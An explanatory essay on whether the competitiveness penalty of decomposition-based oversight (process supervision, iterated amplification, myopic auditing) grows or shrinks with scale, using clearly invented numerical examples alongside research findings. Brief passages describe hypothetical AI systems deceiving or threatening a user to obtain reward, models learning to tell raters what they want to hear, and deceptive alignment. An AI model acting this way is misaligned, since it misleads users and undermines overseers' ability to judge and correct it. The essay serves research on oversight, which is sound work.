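# Does the competitiveness penalty of human-structured decomposition grow or shrink as AI systems scale?

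## Decomposition-based oversight and the bitter lesson

Decomposition-based oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge as a whole. A developer splits a task into subtasks or reasoning steps that a person can understand one at a time, and supervises each one. A system that must work this way may cost more or perform worse than the best system built without that oversight. This difference is called the competitiveness penalty, or alignment tax. OpenAI has noted that any such tax may discourage adoption, because developers are under pressure to release their most capable model.

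Researchers disagree about whether the penalty grows or shrinks as AI systems scale. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. If human-chosen steps are a form of human knowledge, the penalty should grow. Others expect it to shrink because language models learn from human text and may therefore come to reason in ways people can already follow.

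### One question, answered two ways

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a non-profit research lab, describes a process for answering whether iron supplements would help or hurt someone. The first step is to clarify what kind of iron and what benefit the question concerns. The next is to search for candidate papers and check whether each study addresses the question in a similar population, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptably low risk of bias. Studies that fail are discarded and the rest are summarised. If none survive, the question is relaxed and the search is repeated. A person can check each of these steps by opening the paper, and if the summary is wrong, a reviewer can look for the step that caused the error.

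Alternatively, a developer could train a model to answer the question and reward it only for the answer, without telling it which papers to read or how to weigh them. The model may discover signs of an unreliable study that work better than the checklist, but it may also learn which answers people like to hear. The reward might not distinguish between the two, because whether the iron helped takes months to appear and is hard to attribute, so the developer would probably train on a substitute such as a rater's opinion.

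Ought calls the first design process-based and the second outcome-based, and expects most real systems to fall in between. Its example of a mix is WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering system that kept separate stages for searching, extracting and summarising but learned to write search queries that led to highly rated final answers. A process-based system can choose its own subtasks as it goes instead of following a person's list of steps, since breaking up a task is itself a task, as long as a person can understand and judge each piece.

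Ought favours process-based systems but concedes that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric. In end-to-end training, the developer starts with meaningful components and adjusts them all together to raise the whole system's score. The score improves, but the components drift from their original roles. For example, a module that once judged whether a study was relevant now produces whatever signal helps the modules after it. A developer who wants to keep the modules readable has to give up that improvement, and this loss is part of the competitiveness penalty.

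### Iterated amplification

The iron review works because a person can lay out the whole process. Nobody can do that for harder tasks, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to build up to them. One of its examples is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Human snap judgments may be poor, and data on how a design performed take ten years to arrive. But a person can ask narrower questions about usefulness, cost and risk, and break each of those into smaller ones.

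Their scheme, iterated amplification, involves a person H and a model X. They write Amplify^H(X) for the combination of the person with several copies of the model. Training then has four parts, which run in parallel:

1. The person takes a question and poses a subquestion that would help to answer it. The model answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of rounds the person combines the subanswers into a final answer.
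2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate the person's part of this work, which is choosing subquestions and combining subanswers. This reduces the human labour needed.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers until it can give such answers directly, without the subquestions.

The first three parts are amplification and the fourth is distillation. At the start X answers at random, so the person can answer only what they could have answered alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. The person can then break slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of the person. The scheme works only if the person and several copies of X together do better than one copy. The advantage can be small, since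 X can still learn from ten copies that together perform 10% better than one.

The decomposition exists only during training, which matters for the competitiveness penalty. The finished model may solve the problem in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. Users therefore need not run a tree of subquestions every time. The developer still has to pay for training, and the model may inherit mistakes wherever the decomposition produced bad answers for it to copy.

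Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a permutation of up to 64 items and must work out where an item lands after many applications. Applying the permutation 2*k* times can be decomposed into applying it *k* times, then *k* times again to the result. A hard-coded program played the part of the person. Compared with ordinary training on correct answers, amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, since the system had to generate its own training targets. This gives an early estimate of somewhat over two for the compute multiplier, meaning how many times more computation the overseen method needs to match the unrestricted one. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The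 conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because each problem had a tidy decomposition that the researchers knew in advance. They say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

### Process and outcome supervision

Supervising in pieces is simpler with language models that write out their reasoning as they work towards an answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training with outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, to training with process supervision, which gives feedback on the individual steps.

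In one of their examples, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. Outcome supervision rewards this solution in full because the answer is right, while a person checking the steps would mark the nonsensical second step as an error.

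Checking every step by hand is expensive, so researchers train a process reward model to do it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label steps in a model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Their reward model predicts the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so a solution with ten steps, each rated 95% likely to be correct, scores about 0.6. An outcome reward model instead predicts whether the final answer is right, and for these problems a program could supply the training labels at almost no cost.

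Process supervision also requires whoever or whatever judges the steps to understand the task. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design. A developer can train a system to lay out a chip by measuring power consumption and area, without knowing why a layout is good, but judging each placement decision takes detailed expert knowledge. They conclude that process-based methods can be competitive in general only if human understanding improves, and name amplification as one way to improve it.

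Early experiments differed on the size of the penalty. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer error under process and outcome supervision, though outcome supervision used far fewer labels. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model and harder problems, and found their process reward model clearly better than an outcome reward model at picking out correct solutions. OpenAI described this as a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". Later work has weakened the case that either kind of supervision has a built-in advantage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover possible solutions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the length of the task. Those factors could still be large for a long task. *Save the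 Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning now relies on outcome rewards, and that the scores of process reward models are often noisy.

### Training cost and finished performance

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger treats both as necessary, reasoning that doing nothing is safe but useless.

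Under his definition, training competitiveness depends on circumstances as well as on the method. A company a year ahead of its rivals may be able to tolerate doubling its training costs, but doing so could ruin a company only a month ahead.

Hubinger applied both tests to a version of iterated amplification in which the model imitates a person working with the model. On training, he thought imitating human language would probably be efficient enough for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but probably not for fine motor control. On performance, the scheme tends in the limit towards an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so the finished system can do what such a tree can. If some problems require flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the method fails on them. More computation can make up for a training penalty but not for this kind of performance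 penalty, so the compute multiplier for those problems has no finite value.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton drew his lesson from four fields. In chess, researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, with learning through self-play also playing a part. In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition who built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to those who used statistical methods and far more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers hand-designed detectors for edges and other features, then discarded them for neural networks that assume much less about images.

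He sees one pattern in all four. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term. Later the system's progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. The crossover is the scale at which this approach overtakes the one with built-in knowledge.

In Sutton's account, the falling price of computation favors methods that can use more of it. He says most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available. He grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but says that in practice working on one takes time from the other, and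 methods full of human knowledge become too complicated to benefit from the extra computation.

Sutton's argument applies reasonably well to a fixed checklist for reviewing iron studies, since he warns specifically against building in "how we think we think". It applies less obviously to iterated amplification, where the human steps shape only the training data and the model is free to find its own method. His examples also differ from the tasks for which people propose decomposition. Researchers could easily score a chess game or a speech transcript, so search and learning had a definite score to improve, but the transit designs have no such score. Sutton's essay is a historical generalisation with no measured rates, and extending it to tasks without an easy measure of success requires further argument.

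In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel asked Sutton whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton answered that they are clearly a way of using massive computation, but also of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede language models. Patel suggested that language models could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake but has always turned out to be one in practice, and said he could only speculate about why.

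### Two predictions and three kinds of scale

On the first prediction, each increase in scale helps the unrestricted system more than the overseen one, because the unrestricted system can use any method that works, including methods no person would recognise, while the overseen system is limited to steps a person can judge. The penalty would therefore grow, and no serious developer would keep using an oversight method whose penalty looks acceptable today.

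On the second view, the restriction becomes less of a handicap as models scale. Better models divide tasks more sensibly, explain their steps more clearly and help the overseer check them. If they have also learned human-like reasoning from text, the restriction requires little that they would not do anyway, and the penalty shrinks. The penalty could also follow another pattern, such as staying constant with scale.

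Neither prediction can be tested until someone specifies what is scaling. Scaling most literally means increasing training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, and Sutton's argument is mainly about this. Lightman and colleagues worked with models at two sizes, whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of roughly 200. Their results are not two points on the same curve, because they used their large reward model to label the training data for the small ones, and because their large-scale comparison gave process and outcome supervision different training sets.

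Model capability is what a model can do. Better data or a better algorithm can raise it without more compute. The second prediction is mostly about capability, since it depends on models becoming better assistants and clearer reasoners.

Task length or difficulty can change while the model stays the same. Christiano and colleagues varied the size of their toy problems from 8 to 64, and Ought contrasts predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead with predicting them 30 years ahead. A longer task gives the overseer more steps to check and more chances to lose information between pieces. It can also severely weaken the unrestricted competitor because, as Ought points out, outcome data for forecasts over decades are somewhere between expensive and impossible to collect. So the penalty might rise with length for tasks with a clear final score, and disappear for long tasks without one.

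Model capability and task size usually grow together, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. In the toy experiments, the problems became larger each time the model reached 85% accuracy, and developers likewise give longer tasks to stronger models. In a hypothetical case, a better model might cut the compute multiplier on a ten-step task from 3 to 1.5, but its developer then assigns it hundred-step tasks instead, where the multiplier is 4. The penalty would have halved on the ten-step task but grown by a third in typical use.

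## What it means for the penalty to grow or shrink

In the example of the ten-step and hundred-step tasks, each task had a single compute multiplier. Whether the penalty grows depends on how the multiplier changes with scale, so we need to define it as a function. Suppose the unrestricted method uses C units of compute, and the decomposed method needs D units to perform equally well. The multiplier at C is M(C) = D/C. A value of 1 means there is no penalty, and a value below 1 means decomposition needs less compute. D doesn't exist for problems that decomposition can't solve at all, such as those that require Hubinger's flashes of insight.

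*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a function of this kind to compare training algorithms, and warns that the result depends heavily on the reference algorithm. In their extrapolation, one sequence of language models gains about 63% in efficiency each year relative to an architecture from before 2017, and nothing relative to a more recent one. The same problem arises in oversight, where a developer who compares a decomposed system with last year's unrestricted method may find no penalty even when the penalty against this year's best method is large.

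### Four shapes, in one invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the unrestricted method has an error rate of C^(-0.10), where C is in arbitrary units. Its error is about 0.50 at a thousand units, 0.25 at a million and 0.13 at a billion. The penalty for oversight could take any of four shapes.

The simplest case is a fixed additive overhead. The developer spends an extra 1,000 units once, perhaps on working out a good way to divide the task, and afterwards the overseen method performs exactly like the unrestricted one. Then D = C + 1,000, so M(C) = 1 + 1,000/C. The multiplier falls from 2 at C = 1,000 to 1.001 at C = 1,000,000, because the extra 1,000 units become a negligible share of the total.

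If the penalty is a constant factor, the overseen method needs, say, twice the computation at every scale. This can look harmless on a test because error falls slowly with computation. In this example, the overseen method's error would be higher by a factor of only 2^0.10, or about 7%, with the same computation.

The multiplier grows if the overseen method improves more slowly. Let the decomposed method have an error of 0.8 C^(-0.07). The 0.8 gives it a head start, and the smaller exponent means that it gains less from each increase in computation. The crossover is where the two errors are equal:

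C^(-0.10) = 0.8 C^(-0.07), so C^0.03 = 1/0.8 = 1.25, and C = 1.25^(1/0.03) ≈ 1,700.

Decomposition leads up to that point. To find the multiplier, set the decomposed error at D equal to the unrestricted error at C and solve for D:

0.8 D^(-0.07) = C^(-0.10), so D = 0.8^(1/0.07) × C^(0.10/0.07).

Dividing by C gives M(C) ≈ 0.041 × C^(3/7). The multiplier is about 15 at a million units and about 300 at a billion. Every tenfold increase in C makes the multiplier about 2.7 times larger. If the exponents were swapped, so that the overseen method improved faster, the multiplier would fall with scale.

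The last shape is a ceiling on performance, or equivalently a floor on error. Suppose the overseen method matches the unrestricted one until its error reaches 0.2, then stops improving. The unrestricted method reaches 0.2 when C = 0.2^(-10) = 5^10, or about 9.8 million units. Beyond that point, the overseen method can't catch up no matter how much computation it uses.

| Overseen method | Multiplier at 1,000 units | At 1 million | At 1 billion |
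|---|---|---|---|
| Additive overhead of 1,000 units | 2 | 1.001 | 1.000001 |
| Constant factor of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slower improvement | 0.8 | 15 | 300 |
| Error floor of 0.2 | 1 | 1 | No amount is enough |

A developer who tested all four methods at a thousand units would choose the slowly improving one and rank the method with additive overhead tied for last. At a billion units, the method with additive overhead is the best. Sutton's account of built-in knowledge fits slower improvement or an error floor.

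### Extra cost and lost performance can move in opposite directions

Extra resource use and lost performance, which people often treat as interchangeable, change differently with scale in the slower-improvement case. At a million units, the unrestricted error is 0.251 and the decomposed error is 0.304, a gap of 0.053. The gap widens to about 0.062 at 250 million units, then narrows to 0.053 at a trillion because both errors approach zero. Over the same range, from a million to a trillion units, the resource multiplier rises from 15 to about 5,700.

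The difference in error shrinks between 250 million and a trillion units, while the compute multiplier grows, so one researcher could correctly report that the penalty shrinks and another that it grows. The ratio of the errors also grows, with the decomposed method making 21% more errors at a million units and 83% more at a trillion. A claim that the penalty shrinks therefore means little unless its author says which measure they used.

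### Curves measured in practice

The invented exponents are close to some real ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models using transformers, the architecture behind today's large models, and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. They measured each model's loss, which is its error at predicting text, and subtracted the part that no model could remove. The remaining loss was inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reduce the remaining loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. When they compared two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, the ratio stayed roughly constant. Neither comparison involves oversight, but they show that constant and growing multipliers both occur among ordinary ways of training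 language models, and that a small experiment can badly understate a growing one.

Extrapolating such curves is risky because the results depend heavily on the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements they studied together give a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at a small scale fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. In the invented example, raising only the decomposed exponent from 0.07 to 0.08 moves the crossover from 1,700 units to about 70,000 and reduces the multiplier at a billion units from 300 to 11.

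A ceiling is a different problem from slow improvement, and researchers can sometimes separate them early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They fitted each training recipe's pass rate R to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

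R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Recipes differed in their ceilings as well as their speed. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final pass rate, so the two curves cross. For stable recipes, a curve fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well.

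This is better for a developer than the invented error floor, which gives no warning before it takes effect. If an overseen method levels off gradually, a fit of this kind could reveal the ceiling in advance. But Khatri and colleagues didn't fit curves for step-by-step rewards, which they left to future work.

The penalty might also have one part that shrinks with scale and another that doesn't. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a theory in which a model represents safety and each of its capabilities as directions in a mathematical space, and the tax is the degree to which the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions. Some of the overlap comes from the data and remains however wide the model is. The rest arises because the model has too little room to keep unrelated things apart, and it shrinks as the model gets wider. On this theory the tax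 falls with scale but levels off above zero, unless the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the width, in which case the second part doesn't shrink either. A developer can find out which part dominates by plotting the tax for each task against model width. The theory is about alignment training in general and measures overlap rather than computation, but the same plot would be just as informative for decomposition.

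### Christiano's definition of a scalable technique

Paul Christiano, who co-developed iterated amplification, gave a definition that sorts these shapes into acceptable and unacceptable. In his blog essay *Scalable AI control*, available on Arbital, he describes AI control as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want to the best of their abilities. He aims to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values. He calls a technique for doing this scalable if it continues to work, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. It is not scalable if it will eventually break down or needs continuous innovation to keep up.

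He adds that it only makes sense to call a technique scalable with respect to a particular kind of progress, because AI doesn't advance along a single line of capability. His examples are foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better optimisation methods.

Christiano says it would be great if a technique made future AI systems only 1% harder to deploy, or if it took a constant amount of work to apply existing AI techniques to new problems. Of the four shapes, the first is a constant factor of 1.01 and the second is an additive overhead. He objects to a technique that relies on a discovery no one has made yet, or on extra work that is unknown and possibly large, or large relative to all AI research. A multiplier that keeps growing would eventually fail this test, and so would a ceiling. He doesn't say where between 1% and a large share of AI research a constant factor becomes unacceptable.

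One of his examples of failure is a car that learns to drive by imitating a person. A human driver takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, even when expecting the car in front to slow down. A system that imitates the driver perfectly will copy the delay. More computation makes it a better imitator but not a substantially better driver, so it falls behind a system that learns from goals such as avoiding crashes and arriving quickly. This ceiling comes from copying a person's behaviour directly. Amplification tries to avoid it by having the model imitate a person who works with many assistants.

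His other example fails for a different reason. A user rewards an AI system by pressing a button whenever it does a task well. If the system is a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, and a more capable system may also deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. Measured by reward, this arrangement has no competitiveness penalty at any scale, but the user's control over the system gets weaker. A multiplier that stays near 1 is therefore good news only if the oversight still works at the larger scale, because otherwise the developer has kept the penalty low by accepting less oversight.

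### How large a penalty is tolerable

Christiano aimed for an additive overhead that doesn't depend on the problem's difficulty or the AI's capability. But in a companion essay on Arbital, he guessed that society could cope if aligned AI were 10% more expensive, or perhaps even twice as expensive, because it could coordinate well enough and had enough other safeguards. He still thought researchers should aim for zero added expense, because he suspected that many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies would prove completely impractical.

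Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, was more worried than Christiano about market competition. He argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, since customers can easily switch to a competitor. Both are guessing, and much of their disagreement is about how far companies will coordinate. If every developer has to accept the same penalty, none of them loses customers by accepting it.

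A penalty can also be measured as a delay, given how fast the field is improving. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI companies regularly find improvements that cut the computation needed for a given result, most by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a few by about 10. In January 2025 he guessed that together they cut it by roughly a factor of 4 a year. At that rate, and with equal budgets, a developer with a multiplier of 2 would be about six months behind an unrestricted rival. A multiplier of 15 would put it about two years behind, and 300 about four years. Hubinger's company with a year's lead could accept a multiplier of about 4 before losing that lead. These delays assume that every improvement helps the overseen method as much as the unrestricted one, which someone persuaded by Sutton would deny.

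Some uses of AI don't have to compete in a market. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a project to build AI systems that could do alignment research. Answering questions about the project in the online discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, Leike said he understood Christiano to favour relying heavily on process-based approaches, which Leike expected to sacrifice some competitiveness. He thought this shouldn't be much of a problem for automated alignment research as long as the loss wasn't too great. He added that the approach might require a lot more human supervision time, which a compute multiplier doesn't measure.

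In his essay on alignment taxes, Leike supposes that the alignment work for each new generation of AI would take 1% as much computation as developing the new system. A 1,000% tax, which is a multiplier of 11, raises that to only 11%. He thought a factor of 10 or even 100 could be acceptable, depending on how much work there was to do, but he made an exception for taxes that rise from one generation to the next, because they compound. The slower-improvement example illustrates his concern, since with a multiplier of 15 the alignment work takes 15% as much computation as developing the new system. With a multiplier of 300 it takes three times as much, and the exemption from market competition no longer helps much.

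A developer could also restrict the expensive method to the tasks that need it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of an AI system's actions adds only about 10% to the total cost. Spending 300 times as much on them would add about 30%. The post suggests reserving such treatment for work like developing and deploying frontier models. This requires the developer to identify the dangerous actions beforehand. It also works less well if those actions are the hardest ones, where the multiplier is probably highest, and it doesn't work at all if the expensive method can't perform them at any budget.

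The timing of the penalty matters as well as its size. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the safety tax as a function of a technology's capability, and guesses that its peak matters most for whether people manage to bear it. A tax that never exceeded 0.1% should be fairly easy to sustain, while a peak of 1,000 times would take very serious coordination. An additive overhead peaks at the smallest scale, when systems are weak and little is at stake. A growing multiplier peaks with the most capable system built so far, when a developer has the most to gain by dropping the oversight.

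In the same 2023 discussion as Leike, Christiano judged process-based feedback "pretty much competitive in most domains" but said the gap could grow quickly as AI systems improved. He also saw a safety risk in a large gap. If a model does much better when its overseers stop judging its steps, it probably understands things about the world that they don't. That may raise the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. On this view, even a developer with no competitors would have reason to worry about a multiplier of 300.

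## The case that the penalty grows

In a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gave one reason to expect the gap to widen. Suppose an AI system proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The developer can approve the design and see whether the results are good, which amounts to outcome supervision, or reject it because nobody understands it. Christiano said that a developer who rejects it is "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

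The penalty depends on how much of value that space contains. In the same interview, Christiano said that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than a person if it were designed for chess. He thought people use their brains better in science than in chess, but that it wasn't clear how much better. He found it conceivable that an intelligence about as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would far outcompete human scientists. If so, human scientific methods are far from the best possible, and a developer who allows only the steps that scientists can assess gives up a lot.

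People also rely on steps they can't justify. In his interview with Sutton, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no one could work them all out by reasoning. Hunters learn them by copying their elders. An overseer could approve such a step because it has a long record of success, but a step that an AI system has just invented has no record.

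Christiano's answer to the accelerator problem is iterated amplification, which should let the overseer assess more kinds of steps as the model improves. Those who expect the penalty to grow think the overseer will fall behind anyway, or that some good steps have no explanation a person could follow, even with the model's help.

### Byrnes's "potentially infinite" tax

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger claim in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He expects the tax to be very large once AI systems are capable enough for alignment to matter. He calls it "potentially infinite", meaning that the overseen system couldn't do anything significant. The compute multiplier would then have no finite value.

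His target is a version of process supervision that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. The AI thinks inside a sealed environment, for hours if necessary, and nobody has to understand its thinking. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. In a small fraction of cases, an auditor rates the proposal before anyone acts on it, and the developer uses the rating to train the AI. The training applies only to what the AI did since its previous proposal. No training signal depends on what happens after a step, so training can't reinforce manipulation or a grab for resources for having worked. Researchers have since tested this kind of myopic training under the name MONA.

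Byrnes agrees that the scheme solves this problem, but he thinks the solution causes the tax. Training rewards a proposal for how it looks to the auditor, and nothing rewards the AI for moving the project forward. He considers it misleading to compare the scheme to a company that makes its most talented employees explain themselves and manages well enough despite losing some of what they could do. Even a lazy employee knows that someone will read their email and that a performance review is coming in two months. The AI in this scheme is more like a person who believes, on finishing each email, that the world is about to end and that their boss will judge the email without sending it.

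Byrnes gives three reasons to expect such a system to do badly. One is that the auditor lacks context. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but the auditor can't tell because she hasn't been working on the design. Her rating is the only thing that steers the AI towards useful steps, so she has to be able to pick this proposal out of a thousand or a million similar ones, not just confirm that it's sensible. Byrnes thinks she could do so only by redoing a substantial part of the project. If she audits less thoroughly, he expects the project to go much worse than if she had done it herself.

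Gathering information is also a problem. An AI working on laser sensors for cars might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard to settle a point it says it is uncertain about. The auditor can work out whether she would be uncertain, but she can't see whether the AI is. Training therefore favours purchases that she thinks would resolve the AI's uncertainty, even if they wouldn't. Researchers could reward honest reports if they could read the AI's uncertainty from its internal workings, but Byrnes assumes they can't.

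His last reason is close to Christiano's. The AI won't take good actions that people can't see the reasons for, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which commentators at first suspected was a mistake. Byrnes accepts that long audits with AI help would reduce this loss, but doesn't think they would eliminate it.

Byrnes's argument is about actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, the design he expects advanced AI to use. Such a system learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, with one component choosing actions and another estimating how much reward they will bring. He puts the human brain's lifetime learning in the same broad category. He warns that his conclusions might not apply to language models. He also thinks the tax might have been zero or negative for the systems of 2023, because they weren't very good at figuring things out or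 learning from their mistakes.

In a later post, *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, Byrnes still expected future algorithms or training approaches to have abilities that released systems largely lacked, so a small penalty measured on today's language models wouldn't refute him. But he has no measurements of his own, and he worried that there were good answers to his objections that he hadn't looked hard enough for. His point about missing context seems weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning, since the auditor can read the trace, though how much weaker depends on whether the trace is accurate.

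Unlike Karnofsky's version of process supervision, the one in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* also tries to limit the hidden computation between steps. Byrnes doesn't assess Ought's version, but he says that if an AI could do only a little hidden thinking before each proposal, he would no longer worry about it suddenly turning on its developers, but would doubt that it could get much useful work done.

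### Training on a single overall measure

A separate argument applies even if people can understand every step. Suppose people train a system's components separately, each for its own role. End-to-end training can start from that system's parameters and keep only the changes that raise its score on some overall measure. The best score it can reach is therefore at least as high as the fixed decomposition's.

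Ought's example of a system trained this way is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human data or built-in rules. One of its three networks looks like a model of the world, but training adjusts all three together to increase reward, so the states that network predicts don't have to correspond to anything a person would recognise.

This argument shows that the penalty on the chosen measure can't be negative, given enough computation to search for improvements, but not that the penalty grows. It grows only if extra computation keeps finding improvements that the components' assigned roles rule out. The evidence that it does is mostly historical, and even Ought grants that end-to-end systems replaced structured ones in vision and language.

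Ought expects strong pressure, at some point, to tune the components of most digital systems to overall metrics. It suggests that a process-based system might protect its structure by having one component reject another's proposal to change some weights merely because the results improve, on the grounds that the change would blur their roles. Ought admits that the process-based arrangement still looks much less stable than the outcome-based one. Rejecting the change also doesn't reduce the penalty, because the system forgoes an improvement that a competitor can adopt.

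### Beyond human skill

In a forum comment on process supervision, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that the penalty appears somewhere around human-level ability. He predicted that a system will become more human-like as it approaches that level and then start to diverge. In his view, a developer can have only two of three things at once: superhuman performance, a transcript that accurately records how the model reached its answer, and a transcript that people can understand.

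Gwern's example is the chess endgame table, a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A grandmaster may explain one of its moves by saying that the rook needs to get into play, but no short set of concepts explains all the entries. He notes that if grandmasters had exactly the right concepts, they wouldn't choose the wrong move so often.

Another commenter replied that a human-level system with an accurate, readable transcript would already be valuable for safety research. This is close to Leike's view that automated alignment research can bear a high tax, and it accepts that the gap will eventually open. Another possible reply is that, although nobody can judge the endgame table's entries one by one, a person can check the fairly short program that produces them by working backwards from checkmate. Ought makes a similar point about programmers,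 who trust an algorithm because they have reasoned about what each function does. The second reply fails for a trained neural network, because no such program exists for people to check.

The argument that the penalty grows rests on the assumption that as AI systems become more capable, the share of useful steps that people can't judge rises. As a hypothetical example, suppose people can't judge a fraction e of the steps in the best solution, and the system can replace each of those steps with k steps that they can judge. The resulting solution is 1 + e(k − 1) times as long. With k = 10, the multiplier is 1.09 when people can't judge 1% of the steps, 1.45 at 5% and 5.5 at 50%. Its maximum is 10, when people can't judge any of the steps. A rising share therefore makes the penalty grow, but the penalty can grow without limit only if the replacements also get longer or some steps have no replacement.

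### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go offers a partial test, because researchers can measure both how well a program plays and how often it chooses the same move as a person. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol learned first from human expert games and then from playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves.

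The human-trained network was better at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours of training, a crossover of the kind Sutton describes. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used 4 specialised chips and the older program used 48, so the program without human examples was stronger and needed less hardware to run. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, and network size in blocks, which are groups of layers.

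| Network | Training | Agreement with professional moves | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | 3 days on human amateur games | 54.3% | Overtaken by self-play within 24 hours |
| 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 5,185 Elo with search, 3,055 without |

The network that was worse at predicting human moves played much better, so greater skill doesn't require greater similarity to people. Gwern claims more specifically that AlphaGo's agreement with human experts rises as it improves, then falls once it has surpassed them. These figures don't show that fall, since the larger network, which had far more training, agreed with professionals more often than the smaller one did. But the two networks differ in size as well as training, and two final results can't rule out that agreement peaked partway through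 a training run.

The agreement figures also cover only the move that the network rates most likely before any search. Playing this way, the larger network scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Search added the other 2,130 points, and the moves that AlphaGo Zero chose after searching might well have been less human.

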